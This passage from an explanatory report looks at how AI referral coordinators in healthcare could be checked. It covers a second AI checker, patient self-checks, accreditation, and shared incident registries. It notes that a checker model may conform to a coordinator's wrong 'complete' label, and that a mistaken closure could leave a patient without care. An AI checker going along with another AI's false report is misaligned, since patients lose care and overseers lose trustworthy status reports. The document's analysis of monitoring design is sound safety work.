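*Improving Referral and Continuity of Care Through Structured Outpatient Disposition Planning* (Abou Leila, 2026) describes a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, where clinicians had often told patients verbally to see another specialist. A new electronic order created a task for a call centre, whose staff phoned the patient to arrange the visit. The main reported change was in how many referrals clinicians recorded. Recorded referrals between outpatient clinics rose from about one a week to 853, and the call-centre staff reached 80% of patients within nine minutes.

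The study did not evaluate clinical outcomes or cost. Much of the increase probably consists of referrals that clinicians used to make verbally, so the increase does not show how many more patients received care. Abou Leila reports that 73.5% of 15,891 referrals had a "completed next step", but this includes 3,726 booked appointments, whether or not the patient attended. The reported numbers of new consultations and follow-ups add up to 15,516, not 15,891.

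Only about 10% of the hospital's clinicians used the new order, and one organisation both sent and received every referral. The fast phone calls are still promising, since many referrals in the US studies were lost before an appointment was booked. An AI coordinator could make such calls at any hour.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI system could check all 10,000 referrals instead of a sample and compare each letter with the record before it goes out. The vendor's study of AI notes, described earlier, suggests a second system might find errors that clinicians miss.

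A second system could also sort the alarms. Suppose it dismissed 90% of the false alarms in the example and 5% of the real ones. Staff would have 392 alarms to check instead of 3,070, and about a quarter would be real. But the system would also dismiss five real failures, so staff would need to audit a sample of the dismissed alarms.

Relying on an AI checker is risky because the checkers that Fox and colleagues tested often missed omissions. Shehata and Li also found conformity in some models, so a checker that saw the coordinator's "complete" label might go along with it. The checker should therefore assess the evidence before it sees the label.

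A model from another company is not an independent check on the coordinator if both rely on the same outdated directory, because both may accept the same wrong clinic. A simple program that compares the practice's orders with the clinic's appointment list could catch the error, because it uses information the coordinator did not supply. AI is more useful for comparisons that fixed rules handle badly, such as judging whether two differently worded letters describe the same plan.

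The harm from a checker's mistakes also depends on its powers. If it can reopen tasks but not close them, a mistaken objection takes up a few minutes of staff time, whereas mistakenly closing a task could leave a patient without the appointment.

### What the patient can catch

The woman with the nodule could catch most of these errors if she left hospital knowing about the nodule, which clinic should contact her and by what date, and whom to phone if the clinic did not. This check would not depend on any of the providers' record systems. Many patients in the Healthwatch poll already made it without being given that information.

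The panel was concerned that automation could make patients less aware of a referral and the steps they need to take, and recommended letting them see the referral's status. But a patient who sees an incorrect "complete" status may stop following up. Telling patients to phone if nobody has called by a certain date works even when the displayed status is wrong.

The panel also recommended that providers never leave patients and families solely responsible for follow-up. Some patients are too ill to keep calling a clinic, and others do not speak the language of the person who answers. The panel suggested, for example, that the clinic tell the family doctor after three failed attempts to reach the patient. Assort Health's referral agent does not send this notice.

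### Who could run shared checks

A family practice can assign responsibility, set deadlines, run sample audits and inform patients without anyone's permission, but it cannot make an independent clinic acknowledge referrals or report how many it has received.

The main US guidance is for single organisations. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025), by the hospital accreditor the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, advises healthcare organisations on how to use AI tools but does not assess the tools. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that a voluntary certification followed in June 2026 for hospitals and health systems, not for AI products.

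Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first healthcare network to earn the certification. An independent practice that refers patients there could find this somewhat reassuring, but would still need its own way to confirm that each referral had arrived.

The guidance might also lead hospitals to monitor AI coordinators too lightly. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the guidance suggests assessing patient-facing clinical tools more often, and in more detail, than administrative ones. A hospital could reasonably class a booking system as administrative, even though a lost referral can delay a cancer diagnosis. The harm a tool's failure could cause would be a better basis for deciding how closely to monitor it.

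Many providers would lack the resources to do all these checks alone. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen note in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had used their own data to check for bias. AI has no equivalent of the state licensing agencies that assess doctors, but Palmieri and colleagues argue that one authoritative body could likewise do much of the work once for everyone.

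The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories to fill this gap. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that an industry-heavy group could entrench the dominant vendors. A laboratory could test whether a coordinator refuses an invalid address, but local checks would still be needed to test whether a particular lung clinic answers its messages.

Shared incident reporting could reveal faults that are too rare for one practice to recognise. If a fault loses one referral in 1,000, a practice that sends 2,000 a year loses two and may attribute them to chance. Across 500 such practices, the same fault loses 1,000 referrals a year. The Joint Commission encourages organisations to report AI problems confidentially. National Law Review lists several channels, including Patient Safety Organizations, the commission's own process for serious incidents, and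 the Coalition for Health AI's Health AI Registry, which pools blinded reports.

Blinding protects the people who report, but it could hide that two reports describe the same error. For example, one practice might report a missing referral while another clinic reports receiving one it did not expect. A reference number that identified neither the patient nor the provider would let the registry match the reports. Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the failure, so a registry cannot replace acknowledgements and counts.

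Three kinds of organisation could run the counts across providers:

- **The developer** can compare messages cheaply if both providers use its system, but it has a commercial interest in low failure figures.
- **A health insurer** receives a bill after most visits, which is evidence of attendance that the coordinator did not create. The bill may arrive weeks later, and patients belong to different insurers.
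- **A regional body**, such as an exchange that already carries records between providers, has less reason to hide failures. It would need the power to make every clinic take part.

A regional body, where one exists, looks like the best choice to take responsibility for unanswered referrals, though it would need common rules to apply. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that April Savoy, a researcher who studied referrals between institutions, planned to draw up requirements for the technology, policies and workflows needed to close the loop on those referrals. Until providers adopt such rules, the referring practice is the natural choice, because only it is certain to know that the patient needs to be seen.
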